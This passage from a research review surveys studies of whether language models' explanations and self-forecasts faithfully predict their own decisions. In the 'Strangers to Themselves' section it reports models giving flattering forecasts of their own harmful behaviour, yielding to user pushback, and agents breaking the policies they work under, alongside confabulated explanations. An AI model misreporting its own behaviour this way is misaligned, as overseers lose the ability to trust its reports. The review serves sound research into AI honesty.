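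Researchers can remove errors of perception by giving the model the value it needs. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with 12 versions of small open language models. The prompt contained a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and a probability threshold for giving the answer. If the probability is 70%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

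On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.037. Even a model that responded only gradually around the right threshold could score about 0.22. Poor probability estimates can't explain this result, because the prompt supplied the probability. The tester set the thresholds, so the experiment measures whether models follow instructions, not whether their explanations are faithful. To test faithfulness, a tester could tell a model how much of a drawing is red and use the model's own rule to predict its answer.

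Alternatively, the tester could ask the model for its estimate in the same conversation and apply the rule to that. This would have caught Opus 4.6 calling the apple red when its own figures implied otherwise. But the estimate a model reports may not be the one it used to answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model doesn't necessarily decide by reproducing the probability it reports and then applying the stated rule.

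A third option is to test inputs far from the threshold, where a likely error of perception can't change the prediction. With a threshold of 65%, an apple that is 10% red should count as white even if the model's estimate is off by 20 points. But such inputs can't distinguish a threshold of 65% from one of 50%. That requires drawings between 50% and 65% coloured, where errors of perception are most likely to change the prediction.

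## Can models state their own weights or forecast their own answers?

A threshold rule covers a single quantity, but most decisions depend on several. A model that chooses flats might consider both size and noise, and a tester needs to know how it trades one against the other. The model can state a numerical weight for each attribute. It can also, without giving reasons, forecast its own answer to a changed input or name a change that would flip its answer. The tester can check each of these without a simulator.

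### From stated weights to a predicted choice

Suppose a model choosing between two flats states weights of +50 for size and −80 for noise, on a scale from −100 to +100. For each flat, the tester rescales each attribute so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. The tester then predicts that the model will choose the flat with the higher total.

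| | Size | Noise | Total with stated weights (+50, −80) | Total with other weights (+80, −50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 45 − 56 = −11 | 72 − 35 = 37 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 − 16 = 4 | 32 − 10 = 22 |

The stated weights predict flat B, but if the model's real weights were those in the last column, it would choose flat A. Both sets of weights treat size as good and noise as bad, so an explanation can be right about whether each attribute counts for or against a flat and still predict the wrong choice. The calculation also assumes that the model adds up the weighted attributes. A model that instead rejected every flat above a certain noise level would have no true weights to report.

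In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created models with known weights of this kind. They invented 100 agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training data never included the weights.

To find out what weights the models had learned, the researchers gave them new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best accounted for their decisions. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute without stating a choice, so they couldn't infer their weights from their earlier decisions.

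The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

| Model being asked | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report other agents' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row matters because a model could guess common preferences, such as that most buyers like high ceilings. Such guesses are useless when the weights are random, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' choices. The trained models must therefore have learned something about the new preferences that they could report as numbers. For comparison, the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

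Training the models to report their preferences also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. When the models chose for 100 new agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Guessing is harder to rule out here, because a model might use the same common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to report what Valjean would care about.

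The study compared the models' reported weights with their real weights, but did not use the reports to predict individual choices. As the example of the two flats shows, reports can correlate well with the real weights and still fail to predict a close choice. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the models were introspecting, that is, drawing on information about their own workings. Learning the choices could have separately taught the models to report the right weights without introspection.

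### What happens inside a model that reports its weights

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for that difference inside the model. They used adapters to train the open model Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices, and never on reports. Adapters are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

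The model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, its choices matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never became accurate reporters. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions had negative reporting scores, so a tester who relied on their stated weights would tend to get the direction of an attribute's influence wrong. The researchers could not explain why.

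They found two signs that accurate reporting depends on where the model stores its preferences. When they removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, the model that reported accurately lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. A 14-billion-parameter model also reported more accurately when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40. They hypothesize that the machinery for putting things into words can use only information that arrives early enough.

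They then measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the adapter. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of importance, 32 accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and 32 inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. This is evidence that the accurate reports came partly from whatever produced the choices, which comparing answers alone could not have shown.

The measure can't certify an individual model, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. The researchers built all the accurate reporters on the later version of the trained model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the extra training may explain some of the gap between the groups. Some accurate reporters scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are accurate but do not come from the process they describe.

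### Naming the attribute that mattered most

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four ordinary models, which had not been trained on artificial preferences, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as safety and durability, and was better than the other option on at least one. The model gave its choice and said which attribute had mattered most, for example "A. Safety."

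The researchers fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones, with 80.4% accuracy overall. The fitted weights also show which attribute contributed most to a choice, and the model named that attribute in 61.0% of cases. Some of those matches could be luck, because at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option.

Many of the mismatches were near misses. If safety contributes 1.1 to a choice and durability 1.0, a model that names durability is almost right but counts as wrong. Models named a different attribute from the fitted one 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest gap. They almost never named an obviously irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

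Fitted weights are only a reconstruction, so Freedman and Toni checked them by experiment. They took 314 cases in which the model and the fitted weights disagreed about the main attribute, and removed one attribute or the other from the descriptions. Removing the attribute identified by the fitted weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The fitted weights were usually the better guide, though the attributes that models named often mattered too.

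"Safety mattered most" also can't be used for direct prediction when two drugs are equally safe, or when one is slightly safer but much less effective. So in a second test, the models scored all four attributes from 0 to 1, and the researchers added up the scores for each side. The side with the higher total matched the fitted weights' predicted choice 76.7% of the time.

That figure should be compared with a baseline, as a simulator's score should be. Giving all four attributes equal weight was only 11% less accurate than the fitted weights at predicting the models' real choices, so it was right about 70% of the time. A tester can predict most of these choices without any explanation, by picking the option that looks better overall.

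### Forecasting an answer

To make a forecast, a model states the answer it expects to give, which requires no arithmetic. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten models that handle both text and images to make such forecasts. In one task, the model named a film's genres from its plot summary alone. It also stated which genres it would name if it had the poster too, and whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then gave it both the summary and the poster and recorded its answer.

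Two other tasks gave the same mathematical problem in two forms, such as a formula and a graph, and the fourth split six camera views from a car into two sets of three. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of what to leave out make 80 settings. The predicted change is the share of inputs where the model predicted a different answer, and the actual change is the share where its answer differed. The table gives the median for each task, in percent.

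| Task | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Questions about driving scenes | 1.8 | 28.7 |

Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, no answers changed at all.

Repeating the current answer is a strong default because it is correct whenever the missing input makes no difference. On the function task, a model that always forecast "the same" would be right about 93% of the time without knowing anything about itself. A tester who reported only accuracy could mistake this for self-knowledge. Comparing the two rates of change avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model identified the right cases or would have named the right new answer.

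Predicting no change can be the best forecast even when a change is likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model will list the same genres for a film after seeing its poster, and a 70% chance that it will switch to one of dozens of other combinations. Before the model sees the poster, its current answer is still the most likely single outcome. A low rate of predicted change therefore doesn't prove that the model expected no change.

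The question about sufficiency avoids this problem, since a model could call the plot summary insufficient without guessing what the poster would add. In the median setting, models had called the summary insufficient for only 13.9% of the films for which their genre answer later changed. When they called it insufficient, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the 70.1% for all films.

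On the two mathematical tasks, restoring the text changed as many as 82% of one model's answers, because the models read pictures less accurately than text. Their forecasts of no change seem reasonable because the formula and the graph contain the same information, and they would have been right for a reader who understood both equally well.

Some of the measured change has little to do with the missing input. The models gave a self-report with some answers and not with others, and this difference alone changed the genres for a median of 59.8% of films, counting one added or dropped genre as a change. When the researchers used the same prompt format for both answers, actual change on the film task was still 61% to 71% for the eight open models, compared with a predicted 8.8%. This rules out the format as the explanation, but a model that reacts to almost any change to its prompt might have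 changed its answer regardless of what the poster showed.

### How the wording of the question changes the self-report

The forecasting prompt told models to repeat their genres if the poster would not change them, and added that this "is the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing." Models might have been following this cue, so Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings with two of the larger open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The figures are medians for the film task, in percent.

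| Wording | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.3 |
| Sentence about repeating the answer removed | 32.0 |
| Whole question reworded neutrally, without that sentence | 20.9 |
| Change and no change described as equally expected | 17.6 |
| "Insufficient" listed before "sufficient" | 9.7 |

Deleting one sentence from the prompt tripled the predicted change, but these models still underestimated the actual change, which was 68.8%. Across all four tasks, actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 reworded settings. The general finding holds, but the size of the error depends heavily on the prompt. Direct prediction removes the influence of whoever reads the explanation, but whoever writes the prompt can still affect the results.

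Wording also affects models' forecasts of how often they will behave in a certain way. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to forecast their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each school or university subject. A model with self-knowledge should be able to predict the subjects in which it does this most often.

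When models were given only a description of the situation, their forecasts of their own behaviour correlated with it at just 0.04. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour raised this to 0.22, perhaps because a model doesn't have to give a specific rate for its own misconduct. Showing the models the exact test questions gave 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' forecasts about themselves gave 0.35. Addressing the model as "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

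A forecast can be accurate about a model without being based on anything specific to it, as can an explanation borrowed from another model. Similarly, *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that models' numerical ratings of emotional states depended little on whose state the question was about.

Behaviour differed sharply between models on two tests of whether agents break the policies they work under, so self-knowledge could have improved forecasts there. Models' forecasts of their own behaviour scored 0.11 and 0.22, better than the −0.09 and 0.02 for forecasts about agents in general. But other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so even this advantage doesn't seem to come from a model's specific knowledge of itself.

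### Asking for the smallest edit that flips the answer

A third kind of test lets the model choose the counterfactual input. Mayne's summary, also titled *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gives the example of a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to differ for the model to answer "low risk". The model's edit should be valid, meaning that it changes the answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller edit would. If the answer changes at 110, an edit to 110 meets both requirements. An edit to 80 is valid but reveals little about where the answer changes, and an edit to 130 is too small to change it.

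The full study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its three simple datasets, about income, house prices and heart disease, had two to four features each and included every combination of the features' values. By running a model on every combination, the researchers could find the smallest edit that would flip each answer. They asked the model for an edit in one conversation and tested it in a new one, so that the model's first answer could not influence its second.

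When the researchers asked only for an edit that would flip the answer, the models nearly always succeeded but changed more than they needed to. All of o3's edits worked, but on house prices they went further than necessary by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance between two houses. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house expensive, it gave the largest house in the dataset, with the most floors, bathrooms and bedrooms.

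When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models made edits that were too small. On the income dataset, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all datasets, models found the exact smallest edit 2.89% of the time when the request didn't ask for it and 14.9% when it did.

The trade-off arises because a large edit requires much less self-knowledge than a small one. A model can flip its answer by choosing an extreme house size, using only the fact that bigger houses cost more. To find the smallest edit, it has to predict where its own answer changes. A test that checked only whether edits worked would have given o3 a perfect score, even though common knowledge about houses is enough to pass it.

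Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Unstable answers were not the main cause. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits failed every time.
- The measure of distance was not too hard for the strongest models. When o3 had to pick the closest of four houses, it was right every time.
- Twenty rewordings of each request produced similar results for Llama 3.3 70B, unlike the rewordings in the film task.

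The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning. The samples worked out distances correctly but never addressed what the model itself would answer, and they were often written as if some other model were making the prediction. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only slightly, from 21.44% to 23.34%. Mayne suggests that training gives models much less incentive to learn about themselves than about the world.

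A later study of ordinary text seems more favourable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip their own answers. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

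The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, but they could not measure how much larger an edit was than the smallest one that would work, because nobody can list every possible review. Changing "terrible" to "great" easily flips the answer while leaving most of a review intact. Their smallest models also had only about a billion parameters, so part of the trend may reflect whether a model can do the task at all.

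The prompt's wording also affected the results. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and more often fell on words that people had marked as important. But the explanations also became less faithful, because fewer edits flipped the answer.

### Trained and untrained models

The most accurate reports of weights came from Plunkett's and Atkinson's models, which were trained to have artificial preferences. Some of Plunkett's models were also trained to report weights. The studies of named attributes, missing inputs and smallest edits used models without either kind of training.

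Besides the difference in training, the tests require different degrees of precision. Knowing roughly which attributes matter improves a model's correlation score, but a smallest edit fails if the model is slightly wrong about where its answer changes. The untrained models often did well when rough knowledge was enough. They usually named the main attribute when it clearly dominated, and their large edits nearly always worked. They did badly on close choices and small edits, which a tester needs to tell similar explanations apart.

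Training can improve forecasts too. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question, were missing from the prompt. The correct forecasts in the training data described the model's behaviour before this training. The researchers also penalised the model for departing from its original answers, but its behaviour still shifted somewhat.

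If the model had merely memorised its training data, its forecasts should have kept describing its old behaviour after this shift. Where the old and new behaviour implied different forecasts, the model's forecasts matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hint questions, 82% for moral judgements about users' stories and 63% for refusals of requests. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in ways that changed its answers, its forecasts tended to change in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), which suggests that forecasting and answering rely on some of the same internal mechanisms.

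Researchers still dispute whether such results show privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to forecast their own behaviour did better than other models trained to forecast that behaviour. Critics replied that models are best at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. The experiment by Guo and colleagues partly answers this objection, because forecasts from another model, Llama 3.1 8B, also worked as training data for the Qwen model. The Qwen model's forecasts still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

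Blandfort and Pawar had less success training models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow forecasts but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before training. Guo and colleagues had the same problem when they removed the penalty for changed answers. Each of their models also learned about only one kind of cue, and Blandfort and Pawar's gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues report that training on the more varied findings from CHIVE did carry over to planted hints, although the same training produced explanations that misled strong simulators.

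## Can a free-text explanation be tested without an interpreter?

Thresholds, weights and forecasts are easy to test because the tester asks for them in a testable form, but most explanations are ordinary prose. Suppose the loan model writes, "I rejected this application because the repayment would stretch the applicant's budget." To test that sentence, an interpreter has to decide which parts of the application it refers to, how to change them, and what the model should then answer. In recent studies, the interpreter is usually a language model.

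An interpreter's task is narrower than a simulator's, because it should work out only what the explanation implies. This limit is hard to enforce, since a language model that reads the sentence about the budget and predicts approval at a higher income may still be using general knowledge of lending. It may also misread the sentence.

### A reading error that looked like unfaithfulness

Even finding a single word in a paragraph can go wrong. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared each model's stated decision with the action it took. One method of finding the stated decision searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and used the last match. The other had the model write its decision on a labelled line, which a program can read directly.

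| Model | Inconsistent, phrase search | Inconsistent, labelled line | Responses readable by phrase search | Responses readable by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.7 | 51 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 1.4 | 0.7 | 62 |

Poker reasoning often mentions several actions. A model might write, "I should raise, though against a tighter opponent it would be best to call," and then raise. The phrase search would extract "call" and record a contradiction. Wang concludes that the higher rates largely reflect such errors, although the two methods also covered different sets of decisions.

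The labelled line also makes the test easier. The model writes its action soon after the label, so it only has to repeat a word it has just written. The low rates show that models rarely contradict their stated decision, but not that their reasoning led to it.

Wang tested that step separately by asking for four labelled lines: the estimated chance of winning, the price of calling as a share of the resulting pot, a rule, and the decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the price, raise if it was more than 0.05 above the price, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave a chance of 0.42 and a price of 0.167. The chance was 0.253 above the price, so the rule implied a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". It misapplied the rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and all but about one of these errors were on the cautious side. In a further run, telling it to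 apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

Arithmetic was enough to find these errors, because every claim was a number or a word from a fixed list. But the prompt had supplied the rule, so this test, like Moon's experiment, measured instruction following.

An earlier study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), used a language model as the reader. The model scored how consistent each action was with the reasoning given for it, from 0 (inconsistent) to 2 (fully consistent), with 1 for mixed or ambiguous reasoning. Such a model would probably understand the sentence about the tighter opponent, but its scores depend on how it interprets the reasoning.

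### Three ways to test prose

Three recent designs start from an explanation already written as prose, where asking for labelled lines doesn't help, and rerun the target model on new inputs. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) edits a picture to remove whatever the explanation cites. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write tests and predictions from the explanation. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) has the target model write other inputs that would fit the same explanation. The table shows what carries out each step.

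| Step | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the explanation | Language model | Language model | Target model |
| Make the new input | Image-editing model | Program | Target model |
| Set the expected answer | Language model, after seeing the new answer | Language model, before the run | Same output as before |
| Compare it with the new answer | Language model | Program | Calculation |

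All three designs get the new answer from the target model rather than a simulator, but each still uses a language model as the interpreter.

### Editing what the explanation cites

Ding and colleagues test models that answer questions about pictures:

1. The target model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual concepts that the explanation cites and writes instructions for changing them.
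3. An image-editing model changes one concept at a time.
4. The target model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer.
5. A language model judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it. The concept scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

In an example from the researchers' prompts, the target model answers that a man is a doctor, and its explanation mentions his white coat and stethoscope. The editing instruction replaces the stethoscope with large red headphones. Suppose the model still answers "doctor" because of the coat. The explanation doesn't specify whether the coat alone would be enough, so the judge has to decide whether the new answer is consistent with the explanation. The judge reads the new answer before deciding, so it never has to predict what the model will answer.

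The judge also works from the editing instruction instead of the edited picture. If the image editor leaves the stethoscope in place, a correct answer of "doctor" may count against the target model. Another example in the prompts replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello and also changes the man into a woman, although the same prompt allows only one change. If the answer changed, a tester couldn't tell which edit caused it.

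Requiring the new explanation to reflect the edit adds a different problem, because a model can meet the requirement by mentioning the headphones even if neither the headphones nor the stethoscope affected its answer.

On 120 examples, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers used Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the concepts and judge the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555. That drop is half the gap between the best and worst target models, and it puts Gemini 2.5 Flash level with InternVL3-14B, which had scored 0.556. Changing the image editor moved the score by less than 0.03.

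Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model for these steps. That may improve the edits, but a higher score doesn't show that the reading is more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro might also overrate a model from its own family. The published swap covers only one target model and changes the extractor and the judge together, so we can't tell from it which change caused the drop or whether the ranking of target models would stay the same.

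### Writing tests and predictions in advance

Kim and colleagues have the interpreter commit to its interpretation before the target model runs. The target models are policies (programs trained to choose actions) that play a two-dimensional game called Crafter. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A separate language model explains their decisions, so these aren't self-explanations.

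To score an explanation, an evaluator model writes five tests, each with a claim, a change to the game and the action the policy should then take. A program makes the change, runs the policy and checks whether the action matches. For example, if the claim is that the policy attacks zombies because its health is high, the test might lower the policy's health and predict that it will move left.

That prediction goes beyond the explanation, which implies only that the policy will stop attacking. The evaluator has to name one action, so it guesses what the policy will do instead. If the policy moves right instead of taking the predicted action, the explanation fails the test even though its claim was true. Kim and colleagues call their measure simulation accuracy, and the evaluator is a simulator that also chooses its own questions.

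The study was designed mainly to test FAX, a method for writing better explanations. FAX breaks a draft into separate claims, tests doubtful ones by running the policy on changed game states, and removes or rewrites those that fail. Its explanations scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing approach. When the explaining model reviewed its draft without running tests, its explanations scored 0.18, so the improvement didn't come from rewriting alone.

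Some of it may come from FAX and the evaluator using similar checks, since both edit the game state and run the policy. If FAX reports what happened after an edit, the evaluator can turn that report into a test whose result is already known. In a separate experiment with tabular data, the researchers gave copied edits only 0.3 of the usual credit, but they describe no such discount for Crafter.

The score also depends on the evaluator. FAX scored 0.28 when the smaller Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3-32B, though it still came first. Even the same evaluator gave FAX's explanations 0.46 in one run and 0.40 in another, because it wrote different tests each time. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the scores. Kim and colleagues make the same point and warn that 0.46 is not the share of statements in an explanation that are true.

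The evaluator's prior knowledge could also raise scores. On tabular data, a language model that wrote explanations without examining the target model scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70. A random explanation would score about 0.5. The researchers then retrained each target model without its most important feature. The score for explanations written without examining the model fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71.

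### Letting the target model interpret its own explanation

Nguyen and colleagues use no outside interpreter. They ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Other inputs that fit a sufficient explanation should lead to the same output. Nguyen and colleagues set out the steps in their conference slides:

1. The target model answers an input.
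2. It explains its answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. It answers each new input.
5. A calculation compares the new outputs with the original one.

They call the result self-consistent sufficiency. The choice of inputs in the third step matters because they prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation.

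Suppose the explanation for a loan approval is "she has a steady job", but the model actually requires an income of three times the repayment. If everyone in town with a steady job earns that much, the model approves all of them, and the explanation is sufficient. It becomes insufficient if some steady jobs pay too little, because the model then rejects some applicants who have steady jobs. A tester therefore has to specify which inputs count. In this design, the target model's own estimate of which applicants are likely determines this.

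Running the model and comparing its outputs require no interpretation, but writing the new applications does, because the target model has to determine what counts as a steady job and invent people who have one. If it writes near-copies of the original application, the outputs will agree however poor the explanation is. A sufficient explanation can also fail the test if the new applications don't fit it. Label leakage could help an explanation pass, since a model given the words "I approved her because" may invent applicants it would approve.

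Sufficiency is also only part of faithfulness. An explanation that repeated the whole application would be sufficient, because only the original applicant would fit it, but it wouldn't identify what the model relied on.

*Sufficiency is Relative* (2026) found that models' explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models wrote the inputs themselves. The scores agreed with targeted tests, such as planted hints, where both applied, which is useful evidence that the measure detects real failures. Scores were only weakly related to model size or accuracy, though an earlier abstract had described them as unrelated.

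Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were better at writing their own test inputs, but those inputs only had to reverse the model's answer. To score well on sufficiency, a model has to keep whatever its explanation mentions, vary the rest, and still give the same answer, which is harder if the explanation leaves out something important.

### Why a modest explanation can score well

When the tests come from the explanation, different explanations are tested on different cases. Suppose a loan model receives 100 applications, five from people with no income. One explanation is "I reject applicants who have no income." Another is "I approve when income is at least three times the repayment and otherwise reject."

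An interpreter writes five tests for each explanation. The tests for the modest explanation are five applicants with no income. Any sensible loan model will reject them, so the explanation scores 5 out of 5. The interpreter tests the threshold rule with ratios such as 2.9 and 3.1, and the rule might score 3 out of 5. On the full set of 100 decisions, the modest explanation predicts five correctly and makes no prediction about the other 95. If the threshold rule is right on 85 of the 100, it is far more useful, even though it scores lower on the interpreter's tests.

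A vague explanation can also score well. "I look at the applicant's overall financial health" has no coverage, but an interpreter told to write five tests will still write them, perhaps by multiplying the applicant's income by ten and predicting approval. The model will probably pass, and the explanation will get credit for the interpreter's prediction.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation describing a few simple behaviours may get easier tests. They therefore also report informativeness, for which a language model rates how well a user could apply the explanation to new situations, under instructions to ignore whether it is correct. FAX scored 0.90 on informativeness both with and without its claim tests, although its faithfulness score was 0.46 with them and 0.17 without. A high informativeness rating therefore shows that an explanation sounds general, but not that it makes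 many correct predictions.

The sufficiency test tends to have the opposite bias. A vague explanation fits many different applicants, so the model's outputs for them are likely to vary. The outputs are more likely to agree when the explanation is long and detailed, because it then fits only applicants much like the original.

Testing every explanation on the same inputs would remove the difference in difficulty, and Kim and colleagues suggest adding a shared set of inputs. The tester would then need to report coverage as well as accuracy.

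*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in an input most affect the target model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions them. This method can detect the omission if a loan model relies heavily on postcode but never mentions it. A test that varies only the factors cited in the explanation would miss this because it would not vary the postcode.

### Replacing prose with a list of names

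*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) avoids interpreting prose by restricting what the model can write. In one task, eight models or model settings matched clients with financial advisers and chose the three client details that had influenced them most from a fixed list of 18, which included age and financial goals. In the other, they rated how risky a prompt was and chose from a list of eight types of risk.

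When models could use their own words, their lists varied greatly between repeated queries, with an instability score of 0.929 on the adviser task. Using fixed names reduced the score to 0.235. Some of the original instability may have come from models using different words for the same detail, such as "wealth" and "assets". The researchers point out that a stable list isn't necessarily faithful.

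The fixed names let them test each factor directly. To measure whether a factor was necessary, they changed it and counted how often the answer changed. To measure whether it was sufficient, they kept it, hid the other changeable factors, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. On the adviser task, the order in which models listed their three factors had an average correlation of about 0.35 with each measure. On the risk task, the correlations were 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency.

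Models often left out an important factor. In 57.6% of adviser recommendations, changing at least one unnamed factor altered the answer more often than changing the weakest of the three named factors. The figure was 25.8% for the risk task. Part of the difference arises because each client had 15 unnamed details, while a risky prompt contained only three or four types of risk in total. Chance also inflates the adviser figure, because the researchers compared the highest of many scores with the lowest of three, and each score came from only three runs.

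Because of this restriction, the test can show that age matters, but it doesn't check any claim about how. The word "age" identifies what to change, but not which adviser the model should choose for an older client.

### Explanations that run, checked against the correct answer

An explanation could instead be a procedure that someone else can carry out. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) has models write solutions as sequences of operations that don't reveal intermediate values or the final answer. A verifier then follows the steps without seeing the problem. It combines a language model, which interprets the steps, with programs that do operations such as arithmetic. The explanation passes if the verifier reaches the correct answer.

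The verifier reached the correct answer on 98.1% of the GSM8K problems that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly, but on only 38.5% of such problems in HotpotQA. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, while HotpotQA questions require facts from several sources. Yang attributes the low HotpotQA score to the need for outside facts, which the reasoning steps can't supply.

The form of the explanation can also affect how often the verifier reproduces the model's correct answers, even when the model's accuracy barely changes. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, GPT-4o mini answered 71.5% correctly with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 70.0% when told to plan first. The verifier reproduced 95.8% of the correct answers from the ordinary steps but only 45.7% from the plans.

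These scores measure whether a written solution is complete enough for someone else to reach the correct answer, not whether it describes how the model reached its own. A model would pass if it guessed the answer and then wrote a valid solution. The cube puzzle's invented argument might have passed this way if it was sound. A model that used a wrong formula and reported it accurately would fail, which is the drawback of gold labels that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

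The same format could test faithfulness if the tester instead compared the result of following the explanation with the target model's own answer. Suppose a model explains a shopping problem as "multiply the number of boxes by the price, then subtract the discount." The tester could put new numbers into those steps, calculate the result, and check whether it matches the model's answer to the changed problem.

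## Do the same problems arise when the explanation describes a neuron?

Researchers also explain single units inside a model, such as neurons. A neuron computes a number, called its activation, for every word the model reads, and it "fires" when that number is high. A neuron explanation is a short phrase, such as "fires on words about weather", meant to predict when the neuron fires. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so recent work more often explains the features found by a sparse autoencoder. The label "Fictional content and entities" in Anthropic's system card is a feature explanation.

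A phrase that describes a neuron should be easier to test than a self-explanation, because the tester can read the neuron's activation on any text. But someone still has to predict that activation from the phrase.

### Predicting the activation on each word

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and then score the explanations:

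1. An explainer model reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a phrase.
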